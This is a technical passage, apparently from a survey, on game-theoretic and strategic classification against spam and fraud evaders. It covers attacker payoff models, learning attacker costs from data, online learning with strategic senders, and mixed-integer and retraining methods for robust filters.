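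If the learner uses the hinge loss, a spam email has zero loss only if its original score is at least 1 + κ, because the spammer will lower the score by κ. A legitimate email needs a score of only −1 + κ or less, because its sender will lower it too. This is a known variant of the support vector machine that requires a wider margin for one class than for the other. As the penalty for editing grows, κ approaches zero and the method becomes an ordinary support vector machine.

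A second choice is the logistic loss, g(z) = log(1 + eᶻ). It is almost linear for high scores but flattens out for low ones, so a sender who is already safe gains little by editing further. This is closer to what the noise calculation suggests. With ρ still at 0.25, the attacker in the example lowers the score from 3 to about −0.3, compared with −5 under the linear loss. A legitimate sender who starts at −3 moves only to about −3.3, compared with −11 under the linear loss.

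Brückner and Scheffer also consider senders whose loss is the negative of the learner's, which makes them worst-case attackers. Their theorem does not apply to this case, because the learner's loss and its negative cannot both be convex unless they are linear. If the learner uses the hinge loss, the game reduces to the support vector machine for invariances, an existing worst-case method.

### Results on later email

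Brückner and Scheffer tested these models on four collections of about 75,000 to 170,000 emails, covering periods from three months to seven years. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate emails from the oldest 4,000 messages in a collection, then tested it on all the later messages, divided into 20 periods. They repeated this with 20 different training samples. They scored each filter by combining the share of spam it caught with the share of blocked emails that were spam.

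The table shows in how many of the 80 test periods each game model did significantly better and significantly worse than another method. Nash logistic regression is an earlier game by the same authors, in which both players move at the same time.

| Compared with | Worst-case senders | Linear loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 50 better, 8 worse | 54 better, 6 worse | 69 better, 6 worse |
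| Logistic regression | 29 better, 0 worse | 48 better, 6 worse | 57 better, 5 worse |
| Support vector machine for invariances | 10 better, 39 worse | 23 better, 20 worse | 30 better, 18 worse |
| Nash logistic regression | 2 better, 57 worse | 17 better, 33 worse | 16 better, 14 worse |
| Worst-case senders | | 46 better, 17 worse | 48 better, 9 worse |
| Linear loss | 17 better, 46 worse | | 23 better, 10 worse |

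All three game models usually did better than the two methods that ignore attackers. The logistic version won more often than it lost against every other method, although its lead over the Nash model was very small. Most methods did about equally well on the three-month collection, probably because spam changed little in that time. On the one collection where Brückner and Scheffer varied the amount of training data, the game models' advantage also shrank as the data increased.

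The later spam in this experiment came from real spammers rather than from the learner's model of the attacker, which is an important strength. But those spammers were responding to the filters of their day, and their products and templates would have changed anyway. The results therefore show that the game models coped better with change over time, but not how much of that change was evasion.

Brückner and Scheffer also counted the word changes that the logistic model predicts. With ρ at 4, it predicted an average of 32 additions and deletions per spam email and 3 per legitimate one. With ρ at 64, the figures were 16 and 0. The model allowed senders to change legitimate emails, but they mostly left them unchanged because a low score has little room for improvement.

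### Later versions of the game

In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) drop the requirement that the attacker's problem be convex with a single solution. Their attacker chooses how often each word appears in newly generated spam, rather than editing particular emails, and wants the classifier to be as confident as possible that this spam is legitimate. If several choices are equally good for the attacker, the learner prepares for the one that harms the learner most.

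They compared their method with Brückner and Scheffer's on emails from 1993 to 2007 and Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014, training only on the oldest 2,000 items. On email, the new method generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression up to 2001, but it did better than Brückner and Scheffer's from 2003 onwards for at least one setting of how much spam the attacker could generate. On the reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's method did better from 2004 to 2006 and the new one did better from 2012 to 2014, in both cases at every setting.

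These later results are encouraging, but a learner would have to choose the setting before seeing the future data. Performance also depended heavily on where the optimisation started. This may be because the attacker has no modification cost, so nothing in its payoff keeps the generated spam close to anything a spammer would want to send. That may also explain why Benfield and colleagues got their most consistent results by starting from samples of real data. Their proof that the attacker can have several best choices is limited because it uses two settings that generate exactly the same email, so the attacker's choice between them makes no difference to the learner.

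Another line of work assumes that the attacker wants a particular score. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, study an attacker who minimises

(f(x′) − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖²

where z is the desired score and γ sets the cost of editing. The new score is a weighted average of the old score and z. This payoff makes the learner's problem much easier, and several methods can now find the best overall solution, not just a local one. But it is an odd description of a spammer. If the attacker in the two-feature example wants a score of −1 and γ is 1, they lower the score from 3 to ⅓ and stop there. They have damaged the email, and the filter still blocks it. The payoff seems better suited to someone reporting figures to influence a numerical estimate, where getting part of the way is worth something.

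All these attackers calculate their best response correctly. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) instead gives people a payoff based on prospect theory, a psychological model in which losses feel larger than equal gains and people misjudge probabilities, and leaves the rest of the game unchanged. Someone who overestimates a small risk of rejection might move farther past the boundary than the actual risk justifies.

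### When the attacker's gain is the learner's loss

A worst-case attacker tries to maximise the learner's loss by moving up to a fixed distance. Its gain, too, depends on distance from the boundary if the learner uses a surrogate loss that keeps rising past the boundary, as the hinge loss does. Worst-case attackers typically move the full distance allowed, as *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) points out, while attackers looking for the smallest successful change usually do not.

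With a distance limit of 3, a worst-case attacker in the two-feature example lowers the score from 3 to −1.24, while a label-only attacker stops at 0. With a limit of 2, neither can get past the classifier. The label-only attacker doesn't move, so the hinge loss stays at 0. The worst-case attacker lowers the score to 0.17, which raises the hinge loss to 0.83 but wouldn't benefit a spammer.

When there are two labels and both attackers have the same distance limit, they cause the same errors, so much of the excess pessimism in the worst-case model comes from the surrogate loss. This pessimism isn't always harmful, since it led the learner to the better threshold in the earlier one-feature example.

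With more than two labels, a surrogate can also make the worst-case attacker too weak. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) give an example with many classes in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The classifier gives all the classes almost equal probability on one altered image, with the right class barely ahead. On another, it splits almost all the probability between the right class and a wrong one, with the wrong one barely ahead. Only the second image causes an error, but cross-entropy, a common surrogate based on the probability of the right class, is higher for the first. With ten classes, it is about 2.3 for the first and 0.7 for the second, so an attacker who maximises it will choose the harmless image.

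Robey and colleagues conclude that the two players need different objectives. The learner should minimise a surrogate loss that is never lower than the error, and the attacker should maximise the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one. They tested such an attack on nine of the most robust image classifiers then available. Its accuracy estimates were within 0.2 percentage points of those from AutoAttack, a standard but more complicated combination of four attacks.

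The new method's main benefit in training was stability. Late in training, accuracy under attack fell from 46.7% to 39.9% with standard adversarial training, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% with the new method. Robey repeats the argument in a later thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

This objection differs from Brückner and Scheffer's. Robey and colleagues' attacker still wants the learner to make errors, and its objective differs from the learner's only because the usual surrogate measures errors badly. With two labels, this problem disappears, since the instance with the lowest score also has the highest cross-entropy. Using the same payoff for both players can also work. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, prove that if both use the margin, the equilibrium network is as accurate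 under attack as any network with the same structure can be, though training may not find that equilibrium.

Brückner and Scheffer object that real attackers want something other than the learner's failure. Their results only partly support this. The game with worst-case senders did much worse than the other two versions, but the support vector machine for invariances, which also assumes the worst case, did about as well as the linear support vector machine. How a learner implements the worst-case assumption may matter as much as the assumption itself.

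Ehrenberg and colleagues propose a compromise for learners who know something about the attacker's aims. The learner lists the payoffs that seem plausible and trains against the worst of them. If the list contains every possible payoff, this is ordinary worst-case training. With a shorter list, the classifier should lose less accuracy. They tested this on the animal and vehicle photographs described earlier. Some attackers gained only from mistakes within a category, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and others only from mistakes across categories, such as a dog labelled as a truck. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each classifier labelled correctly.

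| Trained against attackers who want | No attack | Mistakes within a category | Mistakes across categories | Any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes within a category | 78.9 | 52.5 | not reported | 40.7 |
| Mistakes across categories | 85.1 | not reported | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Any mistake | 79.8 | 49.6 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

Knowing the attacker's aims raised accuracy under attack by 3 to 6 points. Being wrong about them lowered accuracy by more. A classifier trained only against mistakes across categories lost 12 points when the attacker wanted any mistake. Ehrenberg and colleagues also hedged by sometimes training against attackers with other aims. This reduced the losses from a wrong guess, but against the worst possible attacker it generally protected less well than worst-case training.

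A spam filter has only two labels, so this particular gain isn't available to it. The learner could instead benefit from knowing how much spammers will sacrifice to get past the filter and how large a margin they want.

When the learner knows none of this, the worst-case model has a clear advantage, because no attacker who stays within the distance limit can cause a higher loss than the worst-case attacker, whatever their goal. Some attackers may also actually want the learner to fail. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* (2025) distinguishes evasive adversaries, who avoid detection to reach a goal of their own, from suppressive ones, who benefit from the gap between how well a system could work and how well it does. A spammer is evasive, while a competitor who wants customers to lose faith in an email provider would be suppressive and would be just as happy to see the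 filter block genuine messages.

Vorobeychik criticised zero-sum models in the 2018 paper with Li, then disputed the objection to them in 2023. The two positions are compatible if the worst case is a practical way to generate attacks for training and not a description of what attackers want.

The guarantee also depends on the distance limit, and to choose that limit the learner must judge what the attacker wants. In the two-feature example, the attacker with β = 8 moves a distance of about 5.7, because they value a very low score enough to move that far. A learner who prepared for the worst case within a distance of 3 would have no guarantee against this attacker.

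## What training data reveal about the attacker

To predict how an attacker will respond to a filter, the learner needs to know the attacker's ideal instance, the cost of each change, and how much the attacker gains by getting through. In Li and Vorobeychik's 2014 method, the training data supply only the ideal instances, although they describe the method as inferring the attackers' objectives from the data. They chose the budgets themselves. Their simulated attackers would accept a modification cost of up to 5 and could send 5 test messages in one set of tests, and the limits were 20 and 10 in another. The weights on gain and cost in their 2018 model also come from outside the data.

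### Ideal instances as revealed preferences

Economists say that someone who buys apples when pears cost the same has revealed a preference for apples. This inference depends on what else the buyer could have chosen. If the shop had run out of pears, we could infer much less from the purchase.

Li and Vorobeychik apply this reasoning to spam. A spammer who faces no filter can get any email delivered, so they presumably send the one they like best. Each spam email in the training data is then one attacker's ideal instance, so a learner with 1,000 of them has 1,000 attackers to plan for. In their later paper, *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* (2015), the learner first uses classification to infer what attackers prefer, then decides which items to act on, taking evasion into account.

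The inference depends on correct labels, and a wrong label can do more damage here than in ordinary training. If someone marks a shop's newsletter as spam, the learner assumes that an attacker wants to send it, and guards against every variation within the attacker's budget. If someone marks a convincing scam as legitimate, the learner fails to account for the attacker who sent it.

Training data also help predict what future attackers will do only if those attackers want the same sorts of things as past ones. Spammers who move on to a new product, for example, have new ideal emails, which the old data do not contain.

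The hardest condition to meet is that no effective filter was in place when the spammers wrote their emails. The regular retraining that Vorobeychik describes can violate this condition, because the provider trains on emails that spammers may already have edited to pass the previous filter. Collecting spam at an unfiltered address doesn't solve the problem, because a spammer who sends one template to millions of people will have written it to pass the large providers' filters.

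### Data collected behind an earlier filter

In the one-feature example, the benign instances are at 0, 1 and 4, the attackers' ideal instances are at 5, 6 and 8, and each attacker can move by at most 2. Suppose the learner collects data while an old filter flags everything above 4. The attackers at 5 and 6 move to 4, but the attacker at 8 would have to move by 4, so it stays. The training data then contain malicious instances at 4, 4 and 8.

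A learner who assumes that 4 is the ideal instance of the first two attackers will think they can move another 2, and will set the threshold below 2 to stop them. But one has already used its whole budget and the other has used half, so any threshold below 3 would stop both.

With these three benign instances, the mistake does no harm, because none of them lies between 2 and 3. If a fourth is added at 2.5, the best threshold is 2.5 or slightly higher, which makes one error, the false alarm at 4. The misinformed learner thinks that two errors are the minimum. It actually makes two errors whether it chooses a threshold from 1 to just under 2, which flags the benign instances at 2.5 and 4, or one from 4 to just under 6, which lets two attackers through.

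If the learner chooses the stricter threshold, nobody can evade it, so the attackers go back to sending their ideal instances, which appear at 5, 6 and 8 in the next batch of data. If the learner keeps the threshold at 4, the new data look just like the old data, and retraining doesn't uncover the mistake.

With more features, the same mistake can make a filter too lenient. Suppose the spammer's ideal email contains "cheap" and "viagra", but the spammer added "meeting" and "agenda" to get past an old filter, and the learner mistakes the padded version for the ideal. A new filter treats the office words as signs of spam but lets "cheap v1agra" through. Changing the padded email to "cheap v1agra" takes four edits (three words removed and one added), so a learner who assumes a budget of two edits concludes that the spammer can't send this version, although it is only two edits from the true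 ideal.

Emails that the old filter blocked are more reliable evidence. An attacker with a label payoff gains nothing by editing an email that will be blocked anyway, so the blocked version should be the ideal one. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* relies on this idea. Its algorithm requests labels only for instances that the current classifier rejects and that are likely to be informative. The number of labels needed to come within ε of the best classifier's error rate grows roughly as the number of features times ln(1/ε). The algorithm also tolerates a small share of wrong labels.

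That guarantee assumes the learner knows the modification cost and the original instances are spread evenly over a ball. The even spread means every accepted instance has a mirror image among the rejected ones, so the learner can ignore the accepted ones without losing information. Spam is unlikely to be so symmetrical. In the one-feature example, the old filter blocked only one malicious instance, the one at 8, which is the least useful for setting the threshold. An attacker with a boundary payoff might also edit an email that remains blocked, depending on the exact form of the payoff.

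### What responses to a known filter add

Data from attackers who faced no filter contain no information about costs. Each attacker sends the ideal instance, which costs nothing, whatever the other instances would have cost, so a budget of 2 and a budget of 200 would produce the same data. Learning about costs requires observing how attackers respond to a filter, either in actual use or in an experiment with human subjects.

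| Unknown | Attackers faced no filter | Attackers responded to one known filter, and the learner also knows their ideal instances |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal instance | Observed directly | Already known |
| Relative costs of features | No information | Limits on some ratios |
| Cost budget | No information | A lower limit for those who moved, an upper limit for those who stayed |
| Value of a benign label | No information | The same limits as for the budget, in units of cost |
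| Shape of the boundary payoff | No information | How far each attacker went past one boundary |

With the old threshold of 4, an attacker whose ideal is 6 and who moved to 4 must have a budget of at least 2. An attacker who stayed at 8 would have had to move 4 to reach the threshold, so its budget is below 4. If all attackers have the same budget, it is at least 2 and less than 4. A second filter with a threshold of 5 can narrow this range, because the attacker at 8 would have to move only 3, and its response shows whether the budget is at least 3.

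If many attackers have the same budget, the learner may be able to infer it without knowing their ideal instances. Everyone with an ideal between 4 and 6 moves to 4 to get past the old filter. This hides their ideal instances but leaves a gap in the data from 4 to 6, and the width of the gap is the budget. If budgets differ, the gap has no sharp upper edge and is harder to measure.

The upper limits also assume that attackers know how to evade the filter. An attacker who has only five test messages may stay at 8 because none of those messages got through, even though an edit within the attacker's budget would have succeeded. The learner would then underestimate that budget.

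The features an attacker changes can show their relative costs. The fraud detector from earlier has weights of 3 and 2 on two features. If a fraudster with a linear cost changes only the second feature, it must have the higher ratio of weight to cost, so changing the first feature by one unit costs at least 1.5 times as much as changing the second by one unit. If the learner then raises the first weight to 5 and the fraudster switches to the first feature, the cost ratio is at most 2.5. The true ratio in that example was 2.

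Boundary payoffs are harder to identify. In the earlier two-feature example, with f = x₁ + x₂ − 2 and squared distance as the cost, an attacker with a boundary payoff and β = 8 moves from (3, 2) to (−1, −2), where the score is −5. An attacker who wants only a benign label, but insists on a safety margin of 5 points, would move to the same place if the result was worth the cost. To tell them apart, the learner could make the filter more lenient by one point, so that f = x₁ + x₂ − 3. The first attacker would still move to (−1, −2), but the second would stop at (−0.5, −1.5), because that keeps the same margin with less editing.

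### Learning without estimating the costs

A learner who can keep changing the filter may not need to estimate the attackers' costs. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) studies a game with many rounds. In each round, the learner commits to a linear classifier and one sender responds. The learner sees only the instance that arrives, and then finds out its true label. Only malicious senders edit their instances, and their ideal instances and costs are hidden from the learner and can differ in every round.

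This use of revealed preference is closer to the one in economics, where researchers often study how buyers with unknown tastes respond to a seller's prices. Here the classifier takes the place of the prices, and the learner watches how people respond when it changes.

The attackers in this game have a boundary payoff. They minimise f(x′) + c(x′, x_A), which is Li and Vorobeychik's relaxed objective with β = 1.

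Dong and colleagues measure success by Stackelberg regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the total loss the best fixed classifier would have had once the same attackers had responded to it. The one-feature example with its original three benign instances shows why the attackers' responses matter, even though its attackers have a different payoff. At a threshold of 4.5, the attackers with ideals of 5 and 6 both evade by moving to 4.5. A threshold of 4.2 would make no errors on the resulting data, since every benign instance is at or below 4 and every malicious one is at or above 4.5. But if the learner had used 4.2, the two attackers would have moved to 4.2 and evaded again. The best achievable result is one error, so the threshold of 4.5, which makes two, has a regret of 1 rather than 2.

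The method needs the learner's loss to be a convex function of the weights, so that going downhill leads to the best classifier and not just to a local low point. Dong and colleagues prove that this holds for the hinge and logistic losses if the cost meets certain conditions. It must depend only on the change, be convex, and be positive for every real change. Multiplying the change by k must also multiply the cost by kʳ, for some r above 1. Squared distance qualifies, with r = 2. If the cost is half the squared distance, each attacker lowers the score by ‖w‖², and the hinge loss on a malicious instance becomes

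max(0, 1 − f(x_A) + ‖w‖²)

The learner can't calculate the slope of this loss because x_A and the cost are hidden. Instead, the algorithm makes a small random change to the weights before each round. After a malicious instance arrives, it moves the weights in the opposite direction from that change, by an amount proportional to the loss. Any single step may increase the loss, but on average the steps move in a direction that reduces it. When the sender is legitimate, the features don't depend on the filter, so the learner can calculate the right direction exactly.

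If a fixed share of senders is malicious, the expected regret after n rounds grows no faster than √d·n^¾, where d is the number of features. If none are malicious, it grows as √n. To halve the limit on average regret per round, the learner needs 16 times as many rounds in the first case and 4 times as many in the second. The limit in the first case also rises with the number of features. Ignoring constants, a filter with 10,000 word features would need 100 million labeled emails to bring the limit on average regret down to 1, which is still high for a hinge loss.

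The method does not cover attackers who only want a benign label, because their sudden switch from staying to moving makes the loss non-convex. It also excludes plain straight-line distance as a cost, because with a linear gain and a linear cost, an attacker either stays put or wants to move infinitely far. The method also assumes that attackers care only about the current round. A spammer who sends email every day might send something today to make tomorrow's filter more lenient. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) revisits the game for attackers who look ahead in this way.

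### Learning from altered instances

Other papers on repeated play assume a label payoff and describe the attacker by the set of instances it can switch to. Cohen and colleagues point out that the learner cannot find out how an earlier person would have responded to a different classifier. Without the original features, the learner often cannot determine whether another classifier would have done better.

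*Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) compares four levels of information. In the easiest case, the learner sees a person's original features before choosing the classifier and the altered ones afterwards. In the next, it sees both, but only after choosing. In the third, it sees only the altered features, and in the hardest it sees neither. A spam filter is usually in the third case. Even in the easiest case, the learner sees only one of the responses each person could have made, so it can't simply choose the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk on past data.

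A learner can see the original features by accepting everyone, because nobody then has a reason to edit them. Hutton and colleagues use this in an algorithm for a learner who has a list of n possible classifiers, one of which makes no errors. In most rounds, the learner picks at random from the classifiers it has not yet ruled out. Occasionally it accepts everyone, sees the original features, and rules out every classifier that would have made a mistake. This works because a random choice is probably safe if few of the remaining classifiers would misclassify a person, and if many would, accepting that person rules out a large part of the list.

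Over T rounds with n classifiers, the expected number of mistakes grows no faster than √(T log n). With 1,000 classifiers and a million rounds, the learner accepts everyone in about 2,600 rounds. Hutton and colleagues also give a more complicated algorithm for when no classifier is perfect. Its regret grows at the same rate as in ordinary online learning, more slowly than the earlier T^¾ bound, but the learner must sometimes use classifiers that are not on the original list.

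It would be hard to learn what spammers would send without a filter by switching it off for some emails, because the spammers have to know it is off before they write them. In Hutton and colleagues' model, the learner announces each round's classifier before the person responds. If an email provider secretly switches off its filter for one email in 400, spammers will keep sending camouflaged emails and the provider will learn nothing about the ones they would prefer to send. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier result that a learner who doesn't announce its random choice may have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

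Their algorithms also require the learner to know which changes are possible. *Strategic Littlestone Dimension* (Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang, 2024) relaxes this requirement. The learner sees only altered features and knows only that the set of possible changes belongs to a given family. The paper proves limits on regret both when everyone shares one set of possible changes and when the sets vary from person to person in the worst possible way.

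The learner seems to need some knowledge of the possible changes. Without any, the number of mistakes may have to grow in proportion to the number of classifiers on the list, according to a 2023 result that Hutton and colleagues cite. With 1,000 classifiers, that means on the order of 1,000 mistakes. When nobody edits and one classifier is perfect, about ten mistakes are enough, because each one can rule out half of the list. Results are better when each person can reach everything within some unknown distance, a common assumption but a doubtful one for emails.

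### Preparing for a range of costs

All these learners have to try out filters that may be bad. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* considers cases where that is impossible or too harmful, such as financial regulation or vaccination during an epidemic. The learner gets one chance to choose a classifier, without seeing any responses first.

Even a plausible guess at the cost can lead to many errors. Suppose qualified and unqualified applicants are equally common, and their scores follow two normal distributions with averages 4 standard deviations apart. If all applicants can change their scores and the learner knows how far, the best threshold misclassifies 2.3% of them. By the paper's formula, misjudging that distance by one standard deviation raises the error rate to 8%, and misjudging it by two raises it to 25%. If only the attackers respond, as with spam, the best threshold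 allows for half the distance they can move, so the same misjudgment shifts the threshold only half as far from its best position.

Misjudging the cost of changing a feature matters most when the feature is easy to change. Suppose passing the classifier is worth 1 to the attacker, and moving a distance s along one feature costs √m·s, where m is that feature's entry in the cost matrix. The attacker can then move up to 1/√m. If the learner thinks m is 1 and it is really 1.01, the attacker can move 0.995 instead of 1. If the learner thinks m is 0.02 and it is really 0.01, the error in m is the same size, but the attacker can move 10 instead of 7.1.

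The paper's solution is to give each entry a range and choose the classifier that does best under the worst costs in those ranges. It measures loss with the strategic hinge, which depends on the costs only through the largest change in score that a move of cost 1 can produce. Finding the worst costs for a given classifier therefore requires searching over only one number. After T training steps, the classifier's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most roughly 1/√T plus a term that shrinks as the amount of training data grows. The result limits the error rate for every cost in the chosen ranges, even if the true cost changes over time, but guarantees nothing if the true cost lies outside them.

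The problem is hard partly because a lower cost of changing features also helps qualified applicants who would otherwise be rejected. The lowest plausible cost therefore isn't always the worst for the learner, and a deliberately low guess can fail. In the evasion game, legitimate senders don't change their messages, and a lower cost can only help attackers, so the learner can train against the lowest plausible costs and the highest plausible budget. The strategic hinge loss is also convex in this game, without the extra penalty that the paper adds to make it convex.

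This kind of caution does not always cause more false alarms. In the one-feature example, responses to the old filter show that the budget is between 2 and just under 4. A threshold of 1 stops all three attackers at any budget in that range. It flags only the benign instance at 4, as does the best threshold for a budget of 2. With another benign instance at 2.5, the same caution would cause a second false alarm.

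Alhanouti and colleagues let the current classifier affect future costs, as can happen with test-optional admissions. Their learner chooses a classifier for this year's applicants, whose costs it knows. Next year's applicants are different people, with costs in a range that depends on this year's classifier. In simulations based partly on real admissions data, a learner that allowed for this effect did worse in the first year but better in the second. Its total loss was lower, partly because its first classifier changed the later costs in ways that made gaming harder.

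The learner in that model needs a formula for how its choices affect future costs, but real costs may not follow any formula the method can handle. Alhanouti and colleagues also had to approximate the problem to solve it, although they checked the results against an exhaustive search. A spam filter could have a similar effect on costs if its focus on wording led someone to sell a tool that rewords emails cheaply.

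A learner can assign probabilities to a range of costs instead of preparing for the worst of them. Naveiro and colleagues do this in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (2018). They argue that game models assume the two sides share far more knowledge than is realistic in security. Their learner treats the attacker's decision as uncertain and predicts it with a probability model. The original method works only with two labels and with classifiers that model how each class generates its data, such as naive Bayes. *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) presents a more general version.

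The two approaches can lead to different filters. In the one-feature example with three benign instances, suppose each attacker's budget is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and a false alarm is 1.8 times as bad as a miss. A threshold of 1 stops every attacker but causes one false alarm, for a loss of 1.8. A threshold of 4 causes no false alarms, but the attacker at 5 always evades it and the attacker at 6 evades it half the time, for an expected loss of 1.5. A learner who uses the probabilities therefore chooses 4, while one who prepares for the worst assumes that both attackers will evade a threshold of 4, for a loss of 2, and chooses 1.

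The learner can't get these probabilities from data on attackers who faced no filter, so it needs another source. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) also starts with a learner who is unsure of the attacker's objective, but it places no limits in advance on the form of the classifier. The best strategies in this game follow a formula with adjustable parameters. Roussillon and Loiseau show that a learner can use the formula to update the classifier after each round of feedback, with a regret that does not depend on the number of possible instances.

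## Choosing a classifier against these attackers

A learner who knows the attackers' ideal instances, costs and gains still has to find the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk. This is a bilevel problem, in which one optimisation contains another. To evaluate a classifier, the learner must work out every attacker's best response to it, and must do so again for even a slightly different classifier.

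The learner can try every threshold in the one-feature example, where benign instances are at 0, 1 and 4, ideal instances are at 5, 6 and 8, and attackers can move by at most 2. Trying every classifier becomes impractical when there are many weights to set. With ten possible values for each of 30 word weights, there are 10³⁰ classifiers, and every attacker has about a billion emails to choose from against each one.

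Brückner and Scheffer's equation for each sender's response avoids part of the difficulty, but it doesn't work when each word is represented only as present or absent.

### Writing the responses into the problem

Li and Vorobeychik combine the learner's problem and all the attackers' problems into one mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Standard software can solve such programmes, but the time needed may grow exponentially with their size. The 2014 version covers attackers with a label payoff and a cost budget, and the 2018 version adds attackers with a boundary payoff. The classifier must be linear and trained with the hinge loss and the regulariser that sums the absolute values of the weights.

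The learner first lists possible attacks and calculates the cost of each one to each attacker. These costs don't depend on the classifier. For each attack a, the programme has a variable rₐ that is 1 if the attack passes and 0 if the classifier blocks it. For each attacker i, a variable zₐᵢ is 1 if the attacker chooses attack a and 0 otherwise.

In the invented spam filter example, suppose the spammer's ideal email offers cheap viagra and the spammer has a budget of 4. Adding an office word costs 1, misspelling "viagra" costs 3, and deleting it costs 5.

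| Attack | Cost | Score | rₐ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "meeting" | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Add "meeting" and "agenda" | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Replace "viagra" with "v1agra" | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete "viagra" | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The spammer adds both office words, which gives a hinge loss of 1.5. If the learner changes the weight of "agenda" from −1 to 0, that attack scores 0.5 and no longer passes. The spammer switches to "v1agra", and the loss becomes 1. The programme needs constraints that make the z variables follow such switches. For every attack a′ on the list, it requires

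Σₐ zₐᵢ cₐᵢ ≤ cₐ′ᵢ + M(1 − rₐ′)

where cₐᵢ is the cost of attack a to attacker i and M is a very large number. If a′ passes, the last term is zero, so the chosen attack can cost no more than a′. If the classifier blocks a′, the right-hand side is so large that the constraint has no effect.

The printed constraint doesn't require the chosen attack to pass. In the table, the programme could therefore choose the attack that adds only "meeting", which costs less than any passing attack, and record a loss of 0.5 instead of 1.5. An implementer can fix this by requiring zₐᵢ ≤ rₐ. The list then needs an option to change nothing, which is always available and has a cost equal to the budget.

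The score of the chosen attack, eᵢ, multiplies the z variables by the weights, and a linear programme can't multiply two unknowns. Because z is either 0 or 1, a new variable m can replace the product of z and a weight wⱼ:

−Mz ≤ m ≤ Mz and wⱼ − M(1 − z) ≤ m ≤ wⱼ + M(1 − z)

If z is 0, the first pair of limits forces m to be 0. If z is 1, the second pair forces it to equal wⱼ. The same trick works for products of r and the weights. With a positive score meaning malicious, the whole programme is then to minimise

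Σ max(0, 1 + f(xᵢ)) over benign i + Σ max(0, 1 − eᵢ) over malicious i + δ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

subject to the constraints above and, for every attack Tₐ on the list,

(2rₐ − 1) f(Tₐ) ≤ 0

This last constraint sets rₐ to 1 for negative scores and 0 for positive ones. The printed 2018 programme reverses both this constraint and the hinge formulas. If someone corrects only the hinge formulas, the attackers will look for the lowest-cost attack that the classifier blocks.

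Two shortcuts make the programme small enough to solve. Li and Vorobeychik sort the ideal instances into 100 clusters and use the average of each cluster as one representative attacker. In the 2014 experiments, 80 to 100 clusters gave nearly the lowest error and saved a lot of time. The second shortcut, constraint generation, avoids listing every attack. The learner starts with a list of a few random attacks and solves the programme. It then adds each representative's best response to the resulting classifier and solves the programme again, repeating this until no response is new.

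When the process stops, the list contains the right responses to the final classifier, but the programme may have calculated the wrong loss for classifiers it rejected. Suppose the lowest-cost attack on one of them would leave a score of −0.1, for a hinge loss of 1.1, but isn't on the list. The programme instead uses the loss from a higher-cost attack that is on the list, perhaps with a score of −3 and a loss of 4, and so it rejects a good classifier. The 0/1 loss would avoid this problem, because a missing attack could only make a classifier look better than it is. The learner would then choose that classifier, discover the missing attack and add it. With the hinge loss, the 2014 paper's description of the result as "locally optimal" is safer than the 2018 paper's description of the method as exact.

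In 2014, Li and Vorobeychik compared their method with an ordinary support vector machine and two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's game, using the Enron, Ling-spam and internet advertisement data. Their method had the lowest error in every test. Its classifiers also used more features when the attacker could send more test messages, which fits the earlier finding that small vocabularies are easy to evade. In their 2018 paper, they also report that it did significantly better than a support vector machine with a regulariser chosen to suit the attacker's cost. However, the simulated attackers in these tests behaved as Li and Vorobeychik's method assumes, not as Brückner and Scheffer's does.

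The main weakness is the limit on the number of features, which Li and colleagues put at 10 to 30 and the 2018 paper puts at dozens. Lowd and Meek's filters had almost 290,000 features, and cutting a vocabulary that far would itself make evasion easier.

### Retraining on simulated attacks

Li and colleagues designed a second method, RAD (retraining with adversarial examples), to handle larger problems. The learner trains a classifier in the ordinary way and simulates each attacker's best response to it. The learner then adds these responses to the training data as malicious instances and retrains, repeating the process until no attacker has a new response. RAD can use any learning algorithm without modification, including a neural network.

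Suppose instances in the one-feature example can lie only at multiples of 0.5, and the learner always picks the midpoint of the range of thresholds that give the fewest training errors.

| Round | Threshold | New responses | Training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | two at 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4.25 | two at 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | none | 1 |

In the third round, the two malicious instances at 4 outnumber the benign one there, so the learner makes fewer errors by flagging all three. The attacker at 5 would have to move 2.5 to evade the new threshold, so RAD stops. The only remaining error is a false alarm at 4, which gives the lowest possible adversarial risk.

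The final training loss can never be lower than the lowest adversarial risk. To see why, let w be the final weights, and let Nᵢ contain attacker i's ideal instance and all of that attacker's simulated responses. The final training loss is

Σ l(f(xᵢ), −1) over benign i + Σ Σ l(f(x), +1) over malicious i and all x in Nᵢ + δ Σⱼ |wⱼ|ᵖ

Because RAD has stopped, attacker i's response to the final classifier, O(w, xᵢ), is already in Nᵢ. If we keep only that term for each attacker, the total can't rise, because no loss is negative. What remains is exactly the adversarial risk of the final classifier, L_A(w), which is at least as high as that of the best classifier. Therefore

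final training loss ≥ L_A(w) ≥ lowest possible adversarial risk

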